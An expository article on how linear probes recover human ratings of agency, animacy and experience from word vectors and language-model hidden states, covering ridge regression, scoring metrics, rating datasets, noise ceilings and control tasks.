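# Recovering human ratings of agency and experience from word vectors and language models

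## Word vectors, human ratings and linear recovery

Researchers in psycholinguistics and computational linguistics use linear recovery to test how well a computer can predict people's ratings of word meanings from text. People first rate words on a property, such as how strongly a word brings a taste or a colour to mind, or how far the thing it names can think. A program turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers computed from the texts in which the word occurs. The researchers then look for a weighted sum of those numbers that reproduces the ratings, and test it on words that weren't used to find the weights. If the sum predicts the ratings of these new words, the property is linearly recoverable from the vectors.

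The psychologists VanArsdall and Blunt collected ratings of 1,200 concrete nouns on six scales, including how alive a thing is, how likely it is to move and how far it has goals. *Rating-based property axes*, by Neu, Dillon and Erk, lists the ten highest-rated nouns on each scale. *Chipmunk* is among the ten for being alive, *tornado* for movement and *physician* for goals. A tornado moves a great deal but presumably has no goals, and a chipmunk is alive but does not plan as a physician does. The question is whether a program trained only on text can place these words where people place them on the goal scale.

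A direction in vector space can predict people's goal ratings fairly well for the 1,200 nouns taken together. In *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity*, Neu, Dillon and Erk (2025) fitted a direction to the ratings of four fifths of the nouns at a time, and its predictions for the remaining fifth correlated with people's ratings at .80. How meaningful this correlation is depends on how the vectors are produced, how the direction is fitted and how its predictions are scored.

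### Vectors from text

A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, the same in every sentence. It comes from co-occurrence, that is, from how often the word turns up near each other word. As Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, point out, the best-known methods (word2vec, GloVe and the older latent semantic analysis) learn from nothing else. Write Pᵢⱼ for the probability that words i and j appear within the same short stretch of text, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ for the probability of each word by itself. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. What the vectors record is the departure from that:

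Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ) ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

The logarithm on the right is called pointwise mutual information. A pair of words that appears together as often as expected by chance gets 0. A pair that appears together twice as often as that gets 0.67 by the exact formula and 0.69 by the logarithm. With a vocabulary of a million words, M is a table with a million rows and columns. The embedding methods in effect compress each row to a few hundred numbers by keeping only the strongest patterns in the table (its leading eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue). Words with similar rows get similar vectors, even if they never appear together.

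Neu and colleagues used GloVe vectors of 300 numbers. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, document a recent recipe in full. They took 11.9 billion words and punctuation marks from Wikipedia and newswire, kept the 1.29 million word forms that occurred at least 20 times, counted every pair within a symmetric window of size 10, and fitted vectors of 50, 100, 200 and 300 numbers to the counts. The fitting is a least-squares problem, which *Clinical Concept Embeddings Learned from Massive Sources of Multimodal Medical Data* (2018) sets out compactly. For a word with vector v and a neighbour with vector c that co-occur y times, the program adjusts both vectors and two constants, b and b′, so as to make

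f(y) · (v·c + b + b′ − log y)²

as small as possible over all pairs. The factor f(y) holds down the influence of rare pairs, whose counts are mostly noise. With the settings of Carlson and colleagues, a pair seen ten times counts for 0.18 of a pair seen a hundred times or more.

No single position in a word vector stands for goals or anything else a person could name, yet a weighted sum of the positions can recover go“ratings”. Experiments that deliberately remove text suggest part of the reason. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two names of months occur together. The vectors of the months, which normally lie on a circle in calendar order, still did so at moderate vector lengths. They attribute this to the time of year affecting which words appear near a great many other words, so that the pattern does not depend on any small set of sentences. *On the Emergence of Linear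 Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) similarly reports that the arithmetic by which *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands near *queen* persists after the removal of all the word pairs that exemplify the relation. Neither work looks at goals. But if goal-directedness behaves like the time of year, the position of *physician* depends on hundreds of ordinary neighbours, the verbs and adjectives that go with deliberate action, and hardly at all on sentences stating that physicians have goals.

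### One vector per word from a language model

A static word vector does not change with context. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives the example of *sharp*, which has the same vector in *a sharp pain* as in *a sharp suit*. A language model also starts from a fixed vector for each token (a word or a piece of one), and this starting point is layer 0. Each later layer then recomputes the vector using the surrounding tokens. The result at a given layer is the hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes for a word or text in its context, and it differs between the two phrases. Even layer 0 is not quite a static word vector, because a long or rare word has no entry of its own. Of the names of places and historical figures that Barenholtz gave to Pythia-2.8B, 97% were split into more than one token, so only the later layers could combine the pieces into a name.

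Most ratings, however, belong to a word and not to a word in a sentence. To compare the two, researchers have to get a single vector per word out of a model that produces a new one every time. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, compared three ways of doing it, on ten models and 58 properties of words, most of them human ratings or response times. They gave the model the word by itself; they put it into the fixed question "What is the meaning of the word …?"; or they sampled 50 sentences containing the word from a large web corpus and averaged its hidden states:

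e(word) = (1/50) · [h(word, sentence 1) + … + h(word, sentence 50)]

where h is the hidden state at the chosen layer. Supplying a context of either kind raised the share of variance that a probe could predict by about .11 at the median, and averaging over sentences did better than the fixed question.

The averaged vector is again one fixed list of numbers per word, so it merges the word's uses in different sentences. With a linear method, the rating predicted from the averaged vector is the mean of the 50 ratings that the same weights would give the word in its 50 sentences, because a weighted sum of an average equals the average of the weighted sums.

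Tikhomirova and Wulff also found that the last layer is rarely the best one to use. This bears on older work such as *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features* (Chersoni, Santus and colleagues, 2021), which averaged each word's vectors over 1,000 Wikipedia sentences but took them from the output layer of the models ELMo and BERT. Its figures for these two models may therefore be somewhat too low. For BERT the difference is probably small, because Tikhomirova and Wulff measured an average loss of only about .03 in the last fifth of the layers of encoders (models like BERT that read a whole sentence at once).

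### Fitting the probe

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from fixed vectors. The practice spread with work on sentences. In "What you can cram into a single $&!#* vector", Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on sentence vectors from various networks to predict properties such as the tense of the main verb. They never adjusted the networks to the task, and they made sure that no verb form they asked about occurred in both the training and the test sentences, so that a classifier could not succeed by memorising particular verbs. Ratings are matters of degree, so the probe used here is a regression rather than a classifier.

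Suppose each of n words has a vector of d numbers. The vectors form the rows of an n × d table X, and the ratings form a column y with one entry per word. Each rating is an average over raters. For example, *Exploring word memorability* reports that 250 people each rated up to 120 of the nouns from 1 to 7 on the scale of being alive. The probe consists of d weights, written w, and its prediction for a word with vector x is the weighted sum x·w.

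The textbook way to find w is to minimise the squared differences between the ratings y and the predictions Xw. With vectors this long it tends to fail. Tikhomirova and Wulff drew 4,000 words at a time and trained on four fifths of them, 3,200 words, while the model with the longest vectors, Gemma-3-27B, supplied 5,376 numbers per word. With more weights than words there are in general infinitely many choices of w that reproduce every training rating exactly. They would reproduce random numbers just as exactly, and most of them are useless for a new word. Ridge regression removes the freedom by charging for large weights. It minimises the squared differences plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, and the solution is

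w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, provided that the inverse exists. As λ grows the weights shrink towards zero, and the probe gives up some accuracy on the training words in return for steadier predictions elsewhere.

Researchers must choose λ using only the training set. If they chose the value that scored best on the test words, they would be using those words to build the probe. Barenholtz tries twenty values between 0.01 and 1,000 and keeps the one that best predicts training words left out of the fit. Tikhomirova and Wulff use nested cross-validation, splitting the words into five parts for testing and then splitting each training set again to choose λ.

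Ridge regression does not fully remove the advantage of longer vectors. Barenholtz notes that a probe's score rises with the number of dimensions in its input, and that the hidden states of the language models tested have between 2,048 and 4,096 dimensions, while static vectors have 300. Barenholtz therefore also compares the two after compressing the hidden states to 300 dimensions.

The weights also define a direction f in the vector space, called a property axis. A word's position along it is the projection (x·f)/‖f‖, which is the weighted sum divided by the length of f. One can get an axis without ratings, for example by subtracting the vector of *safe* from that of *dangerous*. Neu and colleagues instead fit theirs to ratings, using a different penalty from ridge regression. When people rate one noun clearly above another, their method penalizes the fit unless the first noun is ahead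 on the axis by at least a set margin. The predictor is still a weighted sum, so their .80 for goals is also a case of linear recovery.

When each word has many ratings, some researchers prefer partial least squares. This method condenses the vectors into a few combinations of their numbers, chosen to vary together with the ratings as strongly as possible, and then uses these combinations to predict all the ratings at once. Chersoni and colleagues used 30 combinations to predict 65 ratings per word.

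### Scoring the predictions

A single split into training and test words wastes data, and the result depends on which words land in the test set. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the words into k parts and tests on each part in turn, after training on the others. In leave-one-out testing, each part is a single word. Chersoni and colleagues used this method, training a new probe for each of their 534 words on the other 533.

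Three scores are in common use, and they reward different things. The coefficient of determination compares the squared errors of the predictions ŷ with those of a guesser who always answers with the mean rating ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. On held-out words, a probe can do worse than guessing the mean and score below 0. When Chersoni and colleagues replaced the word vectors with random numbers, they got −0.73, compared with 0.46 to 0.59 for real vectors. Pearson's correlation r measures only how closely predictions and ratings rise and fall together along a straight line, so it doesn't penalize a probe whose predictions are all too high or span too narrow a range. Spearman's correlation ρ compares only the two rank orders.

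These scores are on different scales, so studies are easy to misread when compared. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) had Mandarin speakers rate words on eleven sensory and bodily dimensions. They recovered the ratings from word vectors with an average ρ of .62, with better results for sight and hearing than for taste and smell. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026) used ridge regression to predict a range of German word norms, with an average R² of .67 and values from .40 to .85 for individual norms. The German average is a good deal stronger than the Chinese one, even though the numbers are close, because R² can never exceed the square of r on the same predictions. An R² of .67 therefore implies a correlation of at least .82, and the r of .80 for goals corresponds to an R² of at most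 .64.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each word has a vector of two numbers and a human rating for goal-directedness from 1 to 7. We train on four words and hold out *chipmunk*. We subtract 4, the midpoint of the scale, from each rating so that we can leave out the constant term.

| Word | Vector | Rating | Rating − 4 | Prediction when left out (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
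| physician | (2, 1) | 7 | 3 | 5.67 |
| squirrel | (1, −2) | 4 | 0 | 4.83 |
| tornado | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 4.00 |
| pebble | (−2, −1) | 2 | −2 | 1.50 |

The diagonal entries of XᵀX are the sums of squares of its columns, 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10 for the first column of X and 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10 for the second. Both off-diagonal entries are the sum of the products of the two columns, 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 0. The entries of Xᵀy are the sums of the products of each column with the shifted ratings, 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 11 and 3 + 0 − 2 + 2 = 3.

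We choose λ from 0, 1 and 10 by leaving out each word in turn, fitting the other three, and predicting the rating of the word left out. With λ = 1 and *physician* left out, the weights are 0.76 and 0.15. The prediction for *physician* is 2 × 0.76 + 1 × 0.15 = 1.67, or 5.67 on the original scale, which is 1.33 too low. The same procedure for the other words gives the last column of the table. The four squared errors, 1.78, 0.69, 1.00 and 0.25, add up to 3.72. The total is 4.00 with λ = 0 and 7.56 with λ = 10, so we choose λ = 1.

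Fitting the probe to all four words gives the weights w = (11/11, 3/11) = (1.00, 0.27), since XᵀX + λI has 11 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. *Chipmunk* has the vector (1, −1), so its predicted rating is 1.00 − 0.27 = 0.73 above the midpoint, or 4.73. If people rated it 4.5, the probe's prediction is 0.23 too high.

One word is not enough for a score, but the four left-out predictions will do to show how the scores differ. The ratings have a mean of 4 and squared deviations from it of 9 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 14, so R² = 1 − 3.72/14 = .73. Pearson's r is .86. Spearman's ρ is a perfect 1, because the predictions put the four words in the right order, although the one for *physician* misses by more than a point. Add two points to every prediction and both correlations stay as they were, while R² drops to −.41. (Even the .73 flatters the probe a little, since the same four words helped to choose λ.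 Nested cross-validation exists to prevent this.)

The arithmetic is the same for 1,200 nouns with 300 numbers each, but the score of .80 for goals leaves three questions open. The first is how well agency can be predicted compared with colour or taste, given that people don't fully agree in their ratings. The second is how much of the .80 could be achieved using only each noun's category, such as person for physician, animal for chipmunk and weather for tornado. The third is whether predicting the ratings well beyond that level would show that a model has anything like the concept of a goal, or only that words for things with goals appear in recognisable contexts.

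## How people rate agency and experience

The score of .80 for goals measures agreement with people's answers to one question about the things that nouns name. Researchers have asked other people quite different questions about agency, such as how strongly a word brings human intentions to mind, whether John chose to break the window, or whether a robot or a dog can make plans. The answers overlap but aren't interchangeable, so what a probe recovers depends on which question its training ratings came from.

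### Aspects of experience in a word's meaning

Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*, set out to describe the meaning of any word by rating it on 65 experiential attributes, such as colour, pain and social interaction. They chose attributes for which studies of animals, patients and brain images point to a distinguishable processing system in the brain. The list has one attribute for colour and none for red or green, because they thought it unlikely that imaging could distinguish separate systems for single colours. *Lemon* and *coffee* should therefore both count as strongly coloured.

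Through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, 1,743 people rated 535 words (434 nouns, 62 verbs and 39 adjectives). In each session, a person saw one word in a sentence that showed which sense was meant, and rated it on every attribute from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much"). Many of the questions make little sense for a given word, so the instructions told raters to answer 0 or "not applicable" in such cases, and gave the example of whether a shoe is an event with a predictable duration. The researchers later converted every "not applicable" to 0. Chersoni and colleagues set out to predict the mean ratings, 65 for each word, which can be downloaded from the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Brain-Based Semantic Representations* page.

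For nouns, every question began "To what degree do you think of this thing as". The endings that come closest to agency are these:

| Attribute | Ending of the question for nouns |
|---|---|
| Human | having human or human-like intentions, plans, or goals |
| Biomotion | showing movement like that of a living thing |
| Caused | caused by some clear preceding event, action, or situation |
| Consequential | likely to have consequences (cause other things to happen) |
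| Cognition | a form of mental activity or a function of the mind |
| Social | an activity or event that involves an interaction between people |
| Communication | a thing or action that people use to communicate |
| Drive | someone or something that motivates you to do something |

Human is the only one of these that amounts to an agency rating, a judgement of how far something has intentions or goals, thinks, or causes events. Despite its name, it concerns having intentions rather than being human. Binder and colleagues included it because they hypothesised that people understand words for intentional beings partly with the brain systems they use to work out what others are thinking.

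Several of the other attributes are further from agency than their names suggest. Cognition concerns whether a word names a form of mental activity, so it fits a belief but not a physician, even though physicians think. Musical instruments scored higher on Cognition than tools and vehicles did, though none of these can think. Drive concerns what motivates the rater, so money could score high although it has no motives. For nouns, Caused is nearly the reverse of agency, because a thing scores high if something else brought it about. For verbs, it concerns whether the action will cause a change. Fitting one probe to nouns and verbs together therefore mixes two different properties, being caused and causing a change.

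Even Human is hard to separate from other attributes of people. Binder and colleagues computed the mutual information between attributes, which is 0 for two independent attributes and 1 for two identical ones. It averaged .049 over all pairs but .320 within a group of Human, Face, Body, Speech and Biomotion, and the same five formed one factor in a factor analysis. A probe that detected words for beings with faces and voices would therefore predict the ratings of human-like intentions rather well, even if it detected nothing about intentions.

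### Things that live, move and have goals

VanArsdall and Blunt studied what makes up animacy, using six scales to separate several meanings of the word. The scales cover being alive, being able to think, being able to reproduce, resembling a person, having goals and being likely to move. Westbury (2023), in *Why are human animacy judgments continuous rather than categorical?*, reports that each noun received at least 19 ratings on the living scale and 25 on average.

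The highest-rated nouns on each scale show how the scales differ. *Kitten* and *frog* are among the ten highest for being alive, while the ten that Neu and colleagues list as highest for goals are all people in demanding positions, led by *president*, *leader* and *governor*. *Ambulance* is in the top ten for movement, along with *tornado*, *squirrel* and *cougar*, although only the ambulance's crew has a purpose in going anywhere. *Expert*, *engineer* and *biologist* are highest for thought, and *mother*, *toad* and *bee* are among the highest for reproduction.

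The scales also differ in which nouns they can separate. In Westbury's breakdown, the average rating for being alive, out of 100, was 96 for animals and 93 for humans, compared with 60 for plants, 49 for imaginary beings and 17 for artefacts. Because animals and humans both score near the top, the living scale barely separates a chipmunk from a physician, whereas a rating of goals does.

The ratings depend heavily on a single word in the question. Westbury compared the living ratings with an older set in which students rated 72 words for animacy. In the older set, humans averaged 60 out of 100, well below the 80 for other animals, and students rated giraffes and babies at about 50, about the same as balls and snow. The two sets share 50 words, and their ratings of those words correlate at only .60. Two probes could therefore each predict one of the sets very well and still disagree about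 many words.

Researchers have no agreed definition of animacy that would settle which question to ask. *Is "earth" an animate thing?* (Félix, Poirier and Pandeirada, 2023) found that they have equated animacy with being human, with being alive, and with moving by oneself towards a goal. The differences also appear outside English nouns. In *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, people rated 128 photographs. They rated both humans and forces of nature as highly unpredictable, but humans ranked highest on agency. *Two routes to actorhood* used pairs of opposite German words, such as aimless and goal-directed or powerless and powerful, to estimate how suitable a noun is for naming the one who acts.

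### Participants in an event

All these ratings are of words or kinds of things. In a sentence, though, agency belongs to a participant in an event, and the same person can have a lot of agency in one sentence and none in the next. John is an agent in *John worked* but hardly in *John died*.

Linguists traditionally gave each participant a role such as agent (the one who does something) or patient (the one to whom it happens). The roles turned out to be hard to assign. In *John ran into the house*, John both starts the movement and undergoes it. As Proietti, Lebani and Lenci, in *On the Proto-Role Properties Inferred by Transformer Language Models*, recount, the linguist David Dowty proposed in 1991 to replace the roles with two clusters of properties. A participant is more of an agent the more of the following it has:

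- it takes part in the event or state of its own will
- it is sentient or perceives something
- it causes an event or a change in another participant
- it moves relative to another participant
- it exists independently of the event (Dowty put this one in brackets)

The patient properties mirror these. A patient may change state, be causally affected by another participant, stay still while another moves, or come into being only through the event. It may also be what Dowty called an incremental theme, a participant whose extent measures how far the event has progressed. In *build a house*, for example, the house is half finished when the building is half done. The participant with more agent properties tends to become the subject of an active sentence. The subject of *build* has all the agent properties. The subject of *fear* is a weaker agent, because someone who fears a dog is sentient but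 neither chose the fear nor caused anything by it.

Each item on Dowty's list is a proto-role property, and people can judge it without training in linguistics. Reisinger and colleagues (2015) showed raters a sentence with one participant highlighted and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how likely it was that the participant had each of twelve properties. They collected judgements for over 9,000 participants of nearly 5,000 verb occurrences. White and colleagues (2016) revised the list to fourteen properties and switched to a collection of English web texts. They gathered 206,018 judgements about 7,144 pairs of a verb and a participant, or roughly two judgements per property for each pair.

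Four of White and colleagues' questions bear on agency. For *John broke the window*, raters would judge how likely it is that John caused the breaking (instigation), chose to be involved in it (volition), was aware of being involved in it (awareness), and was sentient. A participant can have some of these properties without the others. If John tripped and fell against the glass, he instigated the breaking without choosing it. If a tornado broke the window, it instigated the breaking but had none of the other three properties. In *The window broke*, the window is the subject and should score low on all four. Neither a rating of the noun *window* nor a static word vector for it could reflect any difference between the two sentences.

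### Minds that plan and minds that feel

Social psychologists study agency by asking what minds people ascribe to others. In 2007 Gray, Gray and Wegner showed people pictures and short descriptions of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God, and asked about a range of mental capacities. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the answers fell along two dimensions, which Gray and colleagues named agency and experience. Agency includes planning, remembering, communicating and self-control, and experience includes pain, pleasure, joy, fear and hunger. People placed the robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, and about level with a dead person on experience.

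Ladak and colleagues asked 975 adults in the United States four questions from this tradition. Each person rated 13 of 26 entities on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("a great deal"). The two agency questions were to what extent the entity can "make plans and work towards goals" and "exercise self-control". The two experience questions were to what extent it can experience "physical or emotional pain" and physical or emotional pleasure. Respondents rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock.

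"Experience" here means the capacity to feel that people ascribe to a being. It is easy to confuse with an experiential attribute of a word, because research on each includes a question about pain. Binder and colleagues asked how far people think of a thing as "associated with pain or physical discomfort". A dentist's drill would presumably score higher on this question than a mouse, because the word *mouse* does not bring pain to mind. Ladak and colleagues' question concerns the capacity to feel pain, so the mouse should score higher on it, since a mouse can suffer and a drill cannot.

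None of Binder's 65 attributes concerns whether the thing itself can feel. Happy, Sad and Fearful measure the feelings that a thing arouses in the rater, such as the sadness people feel about a funeral. A probe that predicted Binder's Pain ratings perfectly would therefore not show whether the vectors distinguish things that can be hurt. VanArsdall and Blunt's scales also leave out feeling, though they include thinking. The proto-role properties do include whether a participant is sentient.

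Psychologists disagree about how many dimensions mind perception has. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, argue for one. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, adopt Gray and colleagues' two dimensions but mention two models with three. Malle's dimensions are feeling, dealing with reality, and social and moral capacities. Those of Weisman and colleagues are body (presumably capacities such as hunger), heart and mind. Another proposal has five dimensions.

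A gap between average ratings of agency and experience does not by itself show that people judge minds on two dimensions. When Banks and Li asked visitors to fairs, shopping venues and a museum about AI in general, the average was 4.24 out of 7 for agency and 2.31 for experience. Perhaps people have one overall impression of how much mind a thing has, and require more of it to grant feelings than to grant agency. But a single dimension cannot explain why one entity would rank higher on agency and another higher on experience. Gray and colleagues found this reversal between a robot, which was rated as having moderate agency and little experience, and a dog, which was rated as having little agency and a lot of experience. If their finding is correct, a single number per entity cannot account for both ratings.

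Choosing between two dimensions and three is harder, because the result depends on the questions. Ladak and colleagues ask about "physical or emotional" pain in a single question, and do the same for pleasure, so the answers cannot show whether raters distinguish body from heart. The choice of entities also matters. A sample of stones, insects, dogs and adult humans would probably yield a single dimension, because planning and feeling increase together along that series. The sample needs entities such as robots and gods to separate the two.

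### Why the overlap matters

Ratings of nouns depend on the sample in the same way. A factor analysis reduces the ratings to a small number of underlying quantities from which they can be approximately reconstructed. For the 1,200 nouns, it produced a mental factor, which accounts for 79.05% of the variance in the six scales, and a physical factor, which accounts for another 7.02%. Neu and colleagues report that being alive and being able to reproduce load on the physical factor at .96 and .93, while movement loads at only .56. Binder and colleagues needed sixteen factors to account for 81% of the variance in their attributes.

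If we assume for simplicity that each of the six scales shares 79% of its variance with the mental factor, each would correlate with it at √.79 = .89. A probe that recovered this factor perfectly, and nothing else, would score .89 on goals, thought and likeness to a person, without any information specific to goals. The score of .80 for goals is below this level, so it cannot by itself show that the vectors carry anything specific to having goals.

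The size of the mental factor depends partly on which nouns are in the list. Westbury counted 283 names of humans and 273 names of artefacts. A waitress is alive, thinks, moves and has goals, and none of this is true of a chair. With so many nouns of both kinds, almost any two scales will correlate strongly. Nouns that could distinguish the scales, like *tornado* and *ambulance*, are a small minority and have little influence on a correlation over the whole list. But they matter most for a claim about agency specifically. Checking whether a probe puts *president* above *kitten* and *ambulance* below both is more informative than a gain of 0.01 in the overall score.

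### How disagreement limits prediction

People do not give identical ratings, and no probe can predict the accidents of who happened to answer. Let y be the mean rating of a word by k people, and t the mean that the word would get from an unlimited number of similar people. The difference between y and t is noise. If individual ratings of a word scatter around its mean with variance σ², the noise has variance σ²/k, and

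Var(y) = Var(t) + σ²/k

where Var is the variance across words. The best possible predictor would output t itself. Its correlation with the observed ratings is the noise ceiling:

r_max = √(Var(t) / Var(y)) = √(1 − σ² / (k · Var(y)))

No method can score higher, except by luck on a small test set. The ceiling for R² is the reliability of the mean ratings, which is the same expression without the square root.

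For ratings of animacy as livingness, the ceiling is very high. Félix and colleagues had young British adults rate 500 of VanArsdall and Blunt's nouns from 1 to 7, with about 20 ratings per noun. Ratings of the same noun had an average standard deviation of .75, and the nouns' mean ratings had a standard deviation of 2.62. If all nouns are equally noisy, r_max = √(1 − .75²/(20 × 2.62²)) = .998. Doubling the noise variance would only lower this to .996. Other evidence is consistent with near-perfect agreement. The mean ratings of young and older Portuguese adults correlated at .977, and *Exploring word memorability* reports a correlation of .95, over 253 words, between yes-or-no judgements of whether a thing is living and seven-point animacy ratings by other people.

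A ceiling like this depends on the set of words as well as the question. Félix and colleagues found that raters disagree least at the two ends of the scale and most in the middle, where the doubtful cases are. If a set contained only borderline nouns, and the standard deviation were .5 for their true ratings and 2 for individual raters' ratings of the same noun, the ceiling with 20 raters would fall to √(.25/(.25 + 4/20)) = .75. The ceiling also tends to fall when researchers test a probe within one category, because the true ratings vary less there while the raters may disagree just as much. A lower score within a category therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the probe is worse there.

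Adding raters raises the ceiling most when there are few of them. Suppose that individual ratings scatter around a word's mean as much as the true ratings vary between words, so that σ² = Var(t). The ceiling is then .98 with 25 raters and .82 with two. White and colleagues had about two raters for each proto-role judgement, so a correlation of .70 would already be most of the maximum achievable. A single person's ratings would correlate with the true ratings at only .71. A probe may therefore agree with the average better than an individual person does and still be well below the ceiling.

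The agreement figure from Binder and colleagues is unsuitable for this formula. They correlated the 65 ratings that one person gave a word with the group's average ratings of that word, and the mean correlation was .785. The group average included that person's ratings, and they had already dropped the 1,097 sessions in which the correlation fell below .5. More importantly, the correlation is computed across attributes, not across words. Raters can produce a high correlation by agreeing that a lemon has a colour and a taste but no intentions, while disagreeing about whether an army or a jury has more human-like goals. The ceiling for Human depends on how much raters disagree about that attribute, so calculating it requires the spread of individual Human ratings for each word.

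Disagreement among raters can hardly explain why the probe for goals reaches only .80. If the goal scale, like the living scale, has seven points and about 25 ratings per noun, σ² would have to be nine times Var(y) for the ceiling to be as low as .80. Raters of the same noun would then have to differ three times as much as the nouns' averages differ from one another. With a more plausible standard deviation of 1.5 among raters and 2 among the averages, the ceiling would be .99. Most of the shortfall must then come from the vectors or from how the probe uses them.

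## Controlling for what the probe can learn by itself

A correlation such as the .80 for goals is a joint result of the vectors and the probe, and the probe has a great deal of freedom. Chersoni and colleagues, for example, had only 534 rated words for vectors of 300 to 1,024 numbers. Even when a vector has fewer numbers than there are words, so that an exact fit is no longer guaranteed, a probe without a penalty still fits a lot of noise. If n words get random ratings and each has a vector of d numbers, the expected training score of ordinary least squares is

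R² = d / (n − 1)

For 534 words and 300 numbers this comes to .56, or a correlation of .75, although there is nothing to find.

Testing on new words exposes this kind of fit, but a probe can still do well on test items for reasons that have little to do with the property. The test sentences may contain the same words as the training sentences, or the researcher may have used the test words to pick the best layer. The vectors may also encode only that a physician is a person and a pebble is an object, with no further information about goals.

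### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed the case of repeated words. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. A probe could do this by storing one tag per word. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) puts it, the probe may simply learn to map the vector of *walk* to "verb". To measure how much a probe can achieve in this way, Hewitt and Liang proceed as follows:

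1. They draw a random tag for every word in the vocabulary, keeping the 45 tags about as common as they are in the real data.
2. They give every occurrence of a word its random tag, whatever the sentence.
3. They train the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict the random tags.
4. They subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags.

The difference is the probe's selectivity. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and storing its tag. Hewitt and Liang ran this control on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

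| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags but 21.6 points better on random ones, so its small advantage on real tags may come from memorising words. The control can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2), but the probe's selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may appear to encode grammar better only because a probe can identify words more easily from it.

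Selectivity is not always a reliable guide. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, making it the least selective of those compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The researchers came to doubt the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe and never from the model's representations.

The control doesn't work for ratings of single words. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can beat chance on a control task only for test items whose words also occurred in training, and in a study of single words, no test word does. If *physician* gets a random goal rating of 2.3, the random ratings of *squirrel* and *pebble* can't help predict it. The control correlation is therefore about 0 by construction, and the selectivity for goals would be .80 − 0 = .80. Every probe that predicts new words has a selectivity equal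 to its score, so high selectivity can't be treated here as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property, which is how the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets it.

Control tasks do apply when people rate words in sentences, because the same word can then occur in both the training and the test sentences. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained probes on sensory and bodily ratings of words in 358 sentences and tested them on 90 others. With vectors from BERT, the correlation was .67 for the real ratings and .04 for random ones. However, they appear to have drawn a new random rating for each sentence rather than one for each word. If so, the probe could not have succeeded by memorising each word's rating, and a correlation near zero was inevitable, as it is for single words. A more informative check was to give BERT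 the word without its sentence. The correlation was still .54, so much of the .67 does not depend on the sentence.

For a proto-role property such as volition, a proper control would draw one random rating for each verb and assign it to every sentence with that verb. A researcher could also keep all sentences with the same verb on the same side of the train-test split, much as Conneau and colleagues did with verb forms.

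### Chance, length and the choice of layer

Shuffling the ratings among the words shows what correlations can arise by chance. The researcher repeats the whole analysis, including the choice of λ and layer, on perhaps 1,000 different shuffles. The correlations should scatter around zero with a standard deviation of roughly 1/√(n − 1), which is .03 for 1,200 nouns and .11 for 90 test sentences. A correlation of .80 passes this test easily, so the test is more useful for finding mistakes. If the shuffled scores average .10, the analysis has probably let information about the test ratings into the training.

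A related control keeps the ratings in place but replaces each word's vector with random numbers. The random vectors should have as many dimensions as the real ones, because a probe with more dimensions can more easily fit the ratings by chance. Chersoni and colleagues compared all their models with random vectors of 300 dimensions, although ELMo's vectors had 1,024.

A probe can also use the length (norm) of a word vector, which often correlates with the word's frequency, as Klubička and Kelleher (2022) point out in *Probing with Noise*. They replaced vectors with random ones of the same length and trained each probe 50 times to get a 99% confidence interval for the average score. On predicting how long a sentence is from its GloVe vectors, where guessing scores .500, the random vectors still scored .548. When the vector lengths were random too, the score fell to .500. If random vectors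 with the original lengths predict agency ratings, the probe is presumably using frequency or something similar.

Researchers can compare models whose vectors differ in size by using principal components to reduce them all to the same number of dimensions, as Barenholtz does with 300. Principal components are the directions along which the vectors vary most, computed from the training words. This method can be unfair to the larger model, because the directions with the most variation are not necessarily the ones that encode agency. Reporting scores for several sizes, such as 50, 100 and 300, is therefore better than relying on one.

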